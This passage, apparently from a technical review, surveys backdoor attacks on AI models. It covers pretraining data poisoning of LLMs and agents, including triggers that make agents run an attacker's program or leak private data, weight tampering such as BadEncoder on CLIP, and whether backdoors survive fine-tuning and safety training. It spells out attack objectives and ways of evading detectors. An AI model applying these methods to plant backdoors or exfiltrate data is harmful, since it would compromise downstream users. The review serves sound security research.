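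Money is probably the main reason for the gap. Repeating the experiment at GPT-3's scale, with three document counts and three seeds, would take nine training runs. Each would cost about $440,000 on rented H100s, for a total of about $4 million, which is affordable for a large developer but not for a university. The follow-up work in 2026 has moved to smaller models, with Hu and colleagues stopping at 4 billion weights and Graf and colleagues at 1.3 billion.

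### Backdoors that do more than produce gibberish

An attacker gains little from making a model produce nonsense. The attack could block useful answers about a topic whose name is the trigger, but it steals nothing and the victim would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Anthropic's own summary of the study limits the finding to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

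Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out a user's request by issuing commands on the user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned each model into an agent with the usual further training on clean examples. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

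With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the four-billion-weight model issued the command for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. It did so for 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters. Clean models never issued the command. An attacker who used the file path wouldn't have to supply the trigger, because the victim's own files would supply it.

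But 0.1% of that dataset was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare characters as the trigger. Together these contained only slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' 250, because each one was much shorter. The success rate was 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per request. This was a single run, and another with 20 times as many documents reached only 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. They didn't try small numbers of documents with the file path, which was the far more effective trigger.

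Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour and, unlike Hu and colleagues, measured their backdoor without any further training. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at one size, so we can't tell from their results whether a harmful backdoor needs a fixed share of poisoned documents or a larger fixed number. Nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor this harmful through pretraining.

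### Whether filters would remove the documents

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so they skipped the filters that developers apply to web text. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted comments on other people's websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The poisoned text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters:

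$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.13\%$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000. Automated software could do this, but an attacker would more likely skip the pages without comments and post on about 6,300. Graf and colleagues found that poisoned comments passed the filters nearly as often as real ones (5.5% against 7.2%), so the filters removed most of the poisoned comments for reasons unrelated to the poison.

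But their comparison with the 250-document threshold makes the attack look easier than it is. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain only about a thirtieth of the poisoned text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Many websites also block automated posting in ways that don't show up in a copy of the page, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge.

Other tests of filters are no more reassuring. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares poisoned texts from three published attacks with clean versions of the same texts, and the rates at which they pass the filters differ by at most 6.4 percentage points. One attack's rare trigger word made its texts slightly more likely to be rejected, but only because of a filter for high perplexity, which the published pipelines in the comparison don't include. Such a filter might well catch long runs of random tokens, but it would be much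 less useful against Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, which stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary technical prose.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two thirds of planted false claims intact. The gibberish backdoor, which has the best evidence for a low poisoning threshold, is therefore one of the easiest to remove.

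### Whether later training would erase the effect

After pretraining, most current language models are trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that this further training, when done on clean data, can weaken a backdoor or nearly remove it. Brown and colleagues evaluated the original GPT-3 without further training, so it had no such protection.

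The 2026 results for newer models conflict on whether larger models keep more of what an attacker plants. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, about 40% of the planted preference survived instruction training, compared with less than 15% in the two largest. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary training conversations can easily change a general preference for one company over another, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to remove the backdoor.

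## Putting a backdoor into a finished checkpoint

An attacker who tampers with a model's finished weights avoids the wait that makes poisoning training data a gamble. This works on CLIP and any other open-weight model, but only OpenAI, or someone with access to its servers, could have done it to GPT-3. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's service changed only their own version.

The best-known attack of this kind on CLIP is *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021). It altered CLIP's image encoder so that classifiers built on the encoder wrongly assigned almost any picture with a white square in the corner to a class the attacker had chosen.

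### How it differs from poisoning the data

| | Poisoning the training data | Altering a finished checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A web page, an expired domain or an editable article | A copy of the weights |
| Cost | As little as $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M | About $130 of GPU time for an attack like BadEncoder |
| Precision | The attacker cannot test the real model before its release | The attacker can test the altered model and adjust it |
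| Who receives the backdoor | Everyone who uses the developer's model | Only people who take the altered copy |

The $130 is an estimate, at $1 per GPU-hour. Jia and colleagues made 200 passes over 50,000 photographs, or 10 million images, ten times as many as in the $6 fine-tuning run priced earlier. On CLIP's largest Vision Transformer, that comes to about 58 GPU-hours. But their method runs each photograph through the altered encoder twice, with and without the trigger, and once through the original for comparison, which brings the total to about 130 GPU-hours.

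An attacker with the weights also chooses what the model trains on and what the training rewards, while an outsider can only supply examples.

Weight tampering also has the advantage of happening after the developer has finished training. Hu and colleagues point out that developers pretrain language models on uncurated public text but usually keep the data for later training private. A backdoor that an outsider plants through the public text therefore has to survive whatever the developer does after pretraining. Tampering with the finished checkpoint avoids this, so the backdoor only has to survive what the user does.

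### What BadEncoder trains the encoder to do

Jia and colleagues start with a clean encoder $f$ and train a copy of it, $f'$. The attacker needs a trigger $e$, a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of unlabelled photographs, and a reference image $r$ of the target class, such as a photo of a stop sign from the web. Here $x\oplus e$ is photograph $x$ with the trigger pasted on, and $s$ is cosine similarity. With one trigger and one reference image, training minimizes the sum of three terms.

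Photographs with the trigger must resemble the reference image:

$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)$$

The reference image must keep its original embedding:

$$L_1=-s\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big)$$

Ordinary photographs must keep theirs:

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

Each term reaches its lowest value, −1, when the embeddings it compares point in the same direction. The copy starts out identical to the original, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ are already close to −1. Training therefore mostly changes the embeddings of photographs with the trigger, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalise any change to the other embeddings.

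A classifier built on the encoder receives only the embedding of each picture, never the picture itself. If $h$ is the classifier and the attack has worked, then for almost any photograph $x$

$$h\big(f'(x\oplus e)\big)\approx h\big(f'(r)\big)$$

The classifier therefore gives pictures with the trigger the same label as the reference image. This holds even if the user trained the classifier on clean data, because the error is already in the embeddings. A zero-shot classifier, which needs no training, makes the same error. The original CLIP placed the stop sign photo near the text "A traffic sign photo of a stop sign", $L_1$ keeps it there, and the pictures with the trigger end up beside it.

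The argument depends on the user leaving the encoder unchanged. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), people typically use CLIP this way. Fine-tuning the encoder might weaken the backdoor.

### Results on CLIP

Jia and colleagues didn't have CLIP's training data, so they altered its encoder using 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR10, a public collection. They tested the altered encoder on GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign), STL10 (vehicles and animals) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They used both classifiers trained on labelled images and zero-shot classification. For the original CLIP, which has no backdoor, "attack success" is how often it gave the attacker's label to pictures with the white square.

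| Classifier and task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Attack success, original | Attack success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, GTSRB | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| Trained, STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| Trained, SVHN | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| Zero-shot, GTSRB | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| Zero-shot, STL10 | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
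| Zero-shot, SVHN | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The trained classifiers and zero-shot STL10 are better evidence than the zero-shot results on traffic signs and house numbers, because people might use the former. Nobody would rely on a traffic-sign classifier that is wrong 70% of the time, even though the attack on it looks the most impressive, with a success rate of 99.82% and no loss of accuracy. The house-number result is even less informative, since the original CLIP does little better than guessing and already gives the attacker's label to more than half of the pictures with the square.

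The attack lowers zero-shot accuracy on STL10 by 1.8 percentage points, which is 144 extra mistakes on the 8,000 test images. A user could notice this only if they knew the official model's score. With a trained classifier, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, probably because training can adjust to small shifts in the image embeddings, while a zero-shot classifier compares them with text embeddings that the attack doesn't change.

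Carlini and Terzis's poisoned data sometimes fooled only zero-shot classification. BadEncoder fooled both kinds of classifier almost every time, probably because it moves the whole embedding onto that of the reference image and leaves the classifier no other information to use. Its trigger was also larger, a white square of 50 by 50 pixels that covers about 5% of the picture, ten times as much as Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard.

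The attacker's photographs don't need to be related to the task. In tests on a smaller encoder, Jia and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of food, and the attack still succeeded 93% of the time on traffic signs, 85% on house numbers and 98% on STL10. They also planted three backdoors in one encoder, one for each dataset, each triggered by a different coloured square. All three worked at least 93% of the time.

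BadEncoder might not carry over to an assistant like LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's final embedding, but an attacker can design a backdoor for such assistants. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, altered only the image encoders, and the assistants built on them gave the attacker's false description over 99% of the time.

### What makes the attack fail

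To test whether all three terms were necessary, Jia and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a small encoder trained on CIFAR10 and an STL10 classifier that was 76.14% accurate without the attack.

| Requirement removed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Pictures with the trigger resemble the reference image | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| The reference image keeps its embedding | 75.85% | 59.15% |
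| Ordinary pictures keep their embeddings | 50.08% | 9.09% |

A clean encoder gives the attacker's label to 10.38% of pictures with the trigger, so success rates of 9% mean that the attack did nothing useful. The last requirement is meant to protect ordinary accuracy, but removing it also hurts the attacker. Jia and colleagues explain that without it the encoder becomes so poor that the classifier mislabels the reference image and gives the pictures with the trigger the same wrong label.

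The attack can fail for this reason even with all three terms in place. Jia and colleagues tried three photos of trucks as reference images. One gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the others gave 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier didn't label those two photos as trucks. The 0.23% is far below what a clean encoder would give, so the backdoor was presumably working but making the classifier assign pictures to some other class. Using all three together gave 99.24%. An attacker can't see the victim's classifier in advance, but using several clear pictures of the target class would reduce this risk.

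### The defences Jia and colleagues tested

All of these tests used small encoders trained on CIFAR10, not CLIP.

For each class, Neural Cleanse works out a pattern that would make the classifier assign pictures to that class. It then checks whether one class stands out, and reports a backdoor if the anomaly score exceeds 2. Three backdoored classifiers scored 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, so Neural Cleanse missed all of them.

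MNTD trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. Jia and colleagues trained 50 detectors on 200 of each, then tested them on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers. Every detector was 50% accurate, the same as guessing, which is what we would expect if each one gave all 20 classifiers the same label. The backdoored models used to train the detectors came from ordinary attacks on a classifier's training, which BadEncoder doesn't alter.

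They then trained detectors on encoders altered by BadEncoder itself, which should have been easier. Average accuracy was 52%, but the test included only six encoders, so a somewhat better detector might have scored the same. They also concede that more examples could help, since MNTD's developers had used up to 2,048 of each kind.

PatchGuard limits how much any small region of a picture can influence the label. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%. It is also supposed to guarantee a minimum accuracy for any added patch, but here that minimum was zero.

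A newer defence relies on the backdoored encoder giving the wrong meaning to pictures with the trigger. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare a suspect encoder's embedding of a picture with those from independently trained encoders. Good encoders tend to place the same pictures close together, so a large mismatch suggests tampering. Chen and colleagues report substantial improvements against several of the more than ten attacks they tested. However, the defence needs other encoders that the user can trust, and a user who already has a trusted copy of CLIP could use that instead.

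### Attacks that need to know the task

BadEncoder's attacker has to guess which class the victim will care about, but doesn't need the victim's data. Many attacks on language models assume the attacker knows more. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a paper about defences, mainly tests attacks in which the attacker has the user's entire dataset.

An attacker who knows the task can choose which wrong answer the model gives. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in BERT, Google's text encoder, targeting the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They altered 1% of the training reviews by replacing the first word with "Trump" and changing the label to the one they wanted. They trained BERT and a classifier together, then discarded the classifier, since an attacker would publish only BERT. The attack succeeded on at least 99.96% of reviews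 with the trigger, and accuracy on reviews without it fell by at most about one percentage point.

But people who download BERT may use it for something else. Zhang and colleagues built other classifiers on the altered model, including one that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. When the backdoor's target was "negative", the new classifier put 99.88% of the entries that began with "Trump" under "Animal", compared with 6% of ordinary entries. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in three other models, including GPT-2, GPT-3's open-weight predecessor.

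Side effects like this make a popular model riskier for the attacker. The more tasks people adapt it to, the more likely somebody is to notice absurd answers and investigate. An attacker can reduce the risk by training the model to ignore the trigger in several other tasks while implanting the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked even for tasks that weren't part of the training, without spoiling the backdoor.

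### Attacks that work without knowing the task

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) designed a backdoor for an attacker who doesn't know what task the model will be used for. BERT learns by filling in words missing from a text. The researchers continued its training on English Wikipedia, mixing in copies of sentences that contained a trigger, a rare letter combination such as "cf", and had random wrong words as the answers. The model learned to produce misleading embeddings whenever the trigger was present, which should cause errors in almost any system built on it.

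They fine-tuned the altered BERT for ten tasks. On ordinary text, most scores fell by less than 1%, and the worst fell by 7.7%. With the trigger, accuracy dropped from 92% to 51% at judging the sentiment of a sentence and from 84% to 33% on a test with three possible answers, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Question answering scores fell less, from 75 to 61 on a 100-point scale.

The trigger also lowers scores in a model with no backdoor, because it is a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, an unaltered BERT scored 54 on ordinary sentences and 32 with the trigger added. The backdoored model scored zero with the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for 32 points of the 54-point drop.

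An attacker who doesn't choose a task can reach every task at once and needs none of the users' data, but gives up control over the answer. A sentiment classifier at 51% accuracy still gets about half of its answers right, although Chen and colleagues describe the attack as making the model give any answer except the right one.

In one of their tests, which checked whether two sentences mean the same thing, the altered model had an F1 score of zero when the trigger was present, meaning it didn't correctly identify a single matching pair. It probably answered "no" every time, much as Zhang and colleagues' classifier put nearly everything under "Animal". This kind of backdoor is therefore more useful for sabotage than for getting a particular result. An attacker trying to get spam past a filter, for example, might find that the trigger lets all of it through or blocks all of it, and wouldn't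 know which until they tried.

The wrong words also had to be random. When Chen and colleagues replaced the right words with their opposites, the backdoor had almost no effect on the fine-tuned models. They attribute this to opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appearing in the same contexts, which leads a language model to represent them in similar ways.

ONION, a filter that removes words that make a sentence less fluent, caught single triggers and restored normal accuracy in the three tasks tested. It mostly failed when two triggers were side by side, because removing one left the sentence no more fluent.

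Chen and colleagues tested only BERT, and the attack would need some changes to work on a next-word predictor like GPT-3.

### The same attack on world models

Attackers can tamper with the weights of world models as well as those of image and text models. A world model is a learned simulator that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each possible action. A robot's controller can use these predictions to decide what to do. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two world models. They assumed that the attacker controls only the published checkpoint and that the victim builds the controller on clean data.

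The attack begins much as BadEncoder does, by mapping every observation with the trigger to one chosen internal state. That isn't enough to control a robot, because the world model doesn't choose the action. Riaño and colleagues therefore also changed the model's predictions around that state. The altered model predicts that the attacker's action will keep the robot stable there and that every other action will lead to a dead end. A controller trained on these predictions learns to take the attacker's action in that state without ever encountering the trigger. For controllers that search for a plan instead, the researchers altered the predictions so that the search would favour the attacker's action.

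In one test, the victim trained a simulated two-legged figure to walk. Its average score was 961 with the altered model and 958 with a clean one. When a red patch appeared in the camera image, the score fell to 42 and all six joints moved as the attacker had chosen. The same patch had no effect on a controller built with a clean model. The attack was easier to notice with a four-legged figure, because the altered model lowered its score from 697 to 519 even without the patch. The attacker also controlled only eight of that figure's twelve joints.

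Riaño and colleagues also tested a victim with a different goal, who trained the two-legged figure to run. In this test the attacker controlled four of the six joints, but the trigger still cut the score from 445 to 40. As with BadPre, an attacker who doesn't know the task can still cause a failure but has less control over what kind.

Checks on clean data didn't reliably expose the tampering. On measures such as prediction error, three of four altered models were within the normal range for clean ones, and the fourth was a clear outlier. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the failure. One detector blends each observation with clean ones and checks whether the encoder's output stays suspiciously constant. It worked perfectly at first, but did no better than chance after the researchers redesigned the backdoor to evade it. Even with a reliable detector, a moving robot would still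 need a way to respond to a suspicious image.

These experiments were all run in simulation, and each type of controller needed its own version of the attack. Many world models are also still small enough that laboratories can afford to train their own instead of sharing them. Riaño and colleagues expect that to change as the models grow.

### Who is exposed

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that BadEncoder harms only people who get their encoder from an untrusted source. Someone who downloads CLIP from OpenAI receives the original weights, so a third party who has altered CLIP still has to persuade somebody to use the altered copy.

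Jia and colleagues also consider a provider that tampers with its own model before releasing it. Avoiding unofficial copies doesn't protect users from this. Tampering by the provider is the only kind of weight tampering that GPT-3's customers could have faced. OpenAI could have changed the weights at any time, and customers couldn't have checked.

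## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning and safety training

People who build on a checkpoint usually train something on top of it or fine-tune the model itself on their own clean data. That training might remove a backdoor they didn't know about, keeping it out of the downstream system. Experimental results differ on how often this happens. Some backdoors kept working after training on 5,000 clean examples, while others almost disappeared after 2,000.

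Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how much the user changes the model's weights. Someone who prompts GPT-3 or uses CLIP for zero-shot classification changes none of them, so any backdoor remains intact.

### Frozen encoders

People who use CLIP as a feature extractor freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier. If $f'$ is a backdoored encoder, $h$ the classifier, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the user's pictures and labels, training looks for

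$$\min_{h}\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(h(f'(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. Only $h$ varies, so more or better clean data can't correct the wrong embedding that the encoder gives a picture with the trigger.

The classifier $h$ determines whether the label is also wrong. BadEncoder fooled trained classifiers almost every time, while weaker backdoors, such as the one in BadNets and some of Carlini and Terzis's, lost some or all of their effect.

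### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of new weights that a user trains while the original ones stay frozen. In the most common kind, called LoRA, a layer that used to compute $Wx$ computes

$$W'x = Wx + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

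Freezing the pretrained weights $W$ and training an adapter doesn't guarantee that the backdoor keeps working. The adapter adds its output to that of $W$ inside the model, so it can cancel the backdoor's effect. But the backdoor is still in $W$, and removing or replacing the adapter restores it in full.

Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5-turbo worked in a similar way. They took two versions of the model in which they had planted the switch from English to German, using 90 and 180 poisoned examples, and trained both on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these question-answer pairs brought the attack's success rate below 30%. If they are right about the service, one small change to the model largely cancelled another. We can't tell from this test whether an adapter could cancel a backdoor that pretraining had spread through all of a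 model's weights.

### Full fine-tuning

When the user updates every weight, nothing guarantees that the backdoor will survive. In the classic test, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered BERT so that, after a victim fine-tuned it to judge film reviews, the nonsense word "cf" would make it call a negative review positive.

Their analysis explains when fine-tuning should erase a backdoor. Let $L_P$ be the poisoning loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ the loss on the user's clean data. One fine-tuning step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the poisoning loss by approximately

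$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}$$

The two gradients measure how each loss changes as each weight changes. If they point in opposing directions, their product is negative, and the poisoning loss rises, which weakens the backdoor.

In an invented model with two weights, every word uses the first and only the trigger uses the second. If $\nabla L_P=(0.5,\,2)$ and $\nabla L_{FT}=(-0.4,\,0)$, their dot product is −0.2, and each fine-tuning step raises the poisoning loss by $0.2\eta$. The second entry of $\nabla L_{FT}$ is zero because the trigger never occurs in the clean data, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weight. If the clean data did contain the trigger with correct labels, that entry might become −1.5. The dot product would then be −3.2, and the backdoor would fade 16 times as fast.

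Kurita and colleagues used this in two ways. They chose rare words as triggers and gave them embeddings that the model would already connect with praise, expecting fine-tuning to leave those embeddings almost alone. They also added a penalty that discouraged the altered model from having gradients in conflict:

$$L_P+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}\big)$$

An attacker without the victim's data has to estimate $L_{FT}$ from similar data. In the table, "attack success" is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classified as positive after three epochs of fine-tuning on clean data.

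| Data the attacker had | Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (BERT without a backdoor) | none | 4.2% | 92.9% |
| The victim's own | Plain poisoning | 100% | 91.5% |
| The victim's own | With the penalty | 100% | 93.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | Plain poisoning | 14.5% | 83.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | With the penalty | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | Plain poisoning | 100% | 90.8% |
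| Amazon reviews | Plain poisoning | 100% | 91.4% |

The backdoor usually survived even when the attacker did nothing to prepare it for fine-tuning. The one failure is odd because IMDb reviews are about films, like the victim's data, and Yelp and Amazon reviews mostly aren't. Clean accuracy also dropped by almost ten points in that case, so the poisoning seems to have damaged the model more generally. It's hard to tell whether this was bad luck, because there is only one figure per setting.

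BERT is much smaller than GPT-3, and the attacker knew the victim would be sorting reviews. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested larger models that act as agents. A trigger hidden in a web page or a tool's output made the agent send the user's private information to the attacker's server. The researchers took backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with poison rates of 50% for customer-service tasks and 25% for web browsing, and fine-tuned them on clean examples only.

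After fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples, the attack still worked in over 90% of the customer-service tasks, and in 100% of the web tasks. The clean web data came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed, so it should have been nearly ideal for overwriting the backdoor. The fine-tuning did have some effect, since the agents at first got better at their ordinary tasks.

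In another model, by contrast, longer fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples that taught it to answer harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger phrase. They then continued fine-tuning on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, 20 times as much clean data as in the customer-service test, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

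Their fine-tuning settings also damaged the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples cut its score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, though part of the drop occurred because the model stopped giving the letter of its chosen answer. A user who needed those abilities might well have stopped long before 100,000 examples.

None of these experiments involved CLIP. Bansal et al. and Singh et al. did fine-tune CLIP's encoders, but they did it to remove a backdoor they knew about, which is not why an ordinary user fine-tunes a model.

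### Continued pretraining

Some developers continue pretraining an open-weight model, perhaps on medical or legal text. This changes every weight and usually takes far more data than fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives further clean training, using one that makes the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. They poisoned a late checkpoint with five batches of 1,024 examples, each 2,048 tokens long. They then trained it on clean text for the remaining 995 batches of Pythia's original schedule, about 2.1 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened but still worked some of the time.

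The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100, and each further reduction of that size takes ten times as many steps. This trend is unreliable far beyond the measured range, because a logarithmic decline eventually reaches zero and the experiment stopped well before that point.

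How the researchers mixed the poison into the data also affected how well the backdoor survived. They compared three mixtures, all with almost perfect attack success before the clean training began. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after clean training starts can mislead. The researchers decline to say what makes one mixture more durable.

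Clean training also helped the attacker at first by making the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too. Clean pretraining quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. For a while, the user's own training therefore makes people less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

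### Instruction and safety training

A pretrained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then they often use pairs of answers that people have ranked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. With PPO, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the main model to get high scores. The original GPT-3 had none of this training.

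Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives fine-tuning and safety training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The poisoned documents imitated conversations with an assistant, but in different chat formats from the one the finished model would use, because an outsider couldn't know that format in advance.

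They planted three backdoors, each in its own set of models, and the results differed sharply:

- A trigger that made the model write gibberish worked on up to 100% of requests after all the clean training. Without the trigger, the outputs were no more garbled than a clean model's.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions, also survived. In models with more than a billion weights it leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten attack got out of clean models.
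- A trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests did not survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

The gibberish backdoor clearly persisted when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training text, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a similar backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models fall between the two, at about 420,000 tokens. So we don't know whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive safety training, even for the simplest behaviour anyone has tested.

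Hu and colleagues put their poisoned agents through a longer series of stages, ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. At 4 billion weights, the backdoor whose trigger was an ordinary file path worked on 92.0% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. The version with a string of rare characters went from 13.1% to 13.8% to 10.5%. Later stages thus removed little or nothing that had got through the first one. Smaller models kept much less:

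| Weights | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures allow the attacker 32 attempts at each request. If $p$ is the chance on one attempt, and all requests are alike, the rate is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A rate of 92.7% then needs a per-attempt success probability $p$ of only about 8%, and a rate of 10.5% needs about 0.35%. If some requests are more vulnerable than others, the average $p$ must be higher. A low $p$ may not matter to an attacker who can try many times, but these rates aren't comparable with the single-attempt rates in other work. Results also varied a lot between runs. The 10.5% is an average over three trained models, one of which reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged under 6%.

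Reinforcement learning left the backdoor of Boisvert and colleagues in place too. They took a 7-billion-weight model with 200 poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data and trained it further on 200 clean tasks with a method called GRPO. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

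Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never leaked anything and no attempt lost reward for leaking. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that completed the task and also leaked the data would have received full reward. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

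Further training did remove other backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with up to 8 billion weights, to answer harmful requests when the prompt ended with an innocent-sounding sentence. After supervised fine-tuning with 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) poisoned, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time. After DPO or PPO on clean data, its success rate was near zero at every model size.

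Souly and colleagues also applied what they call simulated alignment to the poisoned Pythia model. German output stood in for harmful output in that experiment, so they trained the model to answer German questions in English. With 2,000 such examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

### Why the results disagree

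The kind of update can't fully explain whether a backdoor survives, since DPO made no difference to Hu and colleagues' backdoor but removed Sanderson and colleagues'. Both teams drew on the same collection of safety preferences published by Anthropic, as did Zhang and colleagues. In the three experiments, training with this collection helped remove the backdoors that produced harmful answers but left intact those that produced gibberish, leaked prompts or ran commands.

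That suggests looking at whether the clean training was aimed at the behaviour the attacker had planted.

| Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Aimed at that behaviour? | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a review positive (Kurita and colleagues) | Film reviews | No | 100% in most settings |
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Conversation and safety | No | Up to 100% |
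| Running a command (Hu and colleagues) | Instructions, safety, command-line tasks | No | 92.7% or 10.5%, in 32 attempts |
| Leaking data (Boisvert and colleagues) | Agent tasks | No | Over 90% |
| Harmful answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Conversation and safety | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Harmful answers (Sanderson and colleagues) | Safety preferences | Yes | Near zero |
| German answers (Souly and colleagues) | German questions answered in English | Yes | Near zero, or under 30% |
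| Harmful answers (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 harmless instructions | No | Near zero |

The pattern fits the gradient argument. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely in general, and this can extend to the triggered answers even though the trigger never appears in the data. A model that already writes fluently without the trigger learns little from more fluent text, so this training barely changes its gibberish backdoor. The film reviews fit too, because "positive" is the right answer for many of them, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to avoid it.

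This is still conjecture, since nobody designed these experiments to test it. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they kept the models, the dose and the clean training the same and varied only the behaviour. But they explain the failure of harmful answers differently, suggesting that their models had too little pretraining to learn something so complicated. The trigger did make their poisoned models produce incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. Sanderson and colleagues' models had clearly learned the behaviour before losing it, which favours the conjecture, although they were poisoned during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

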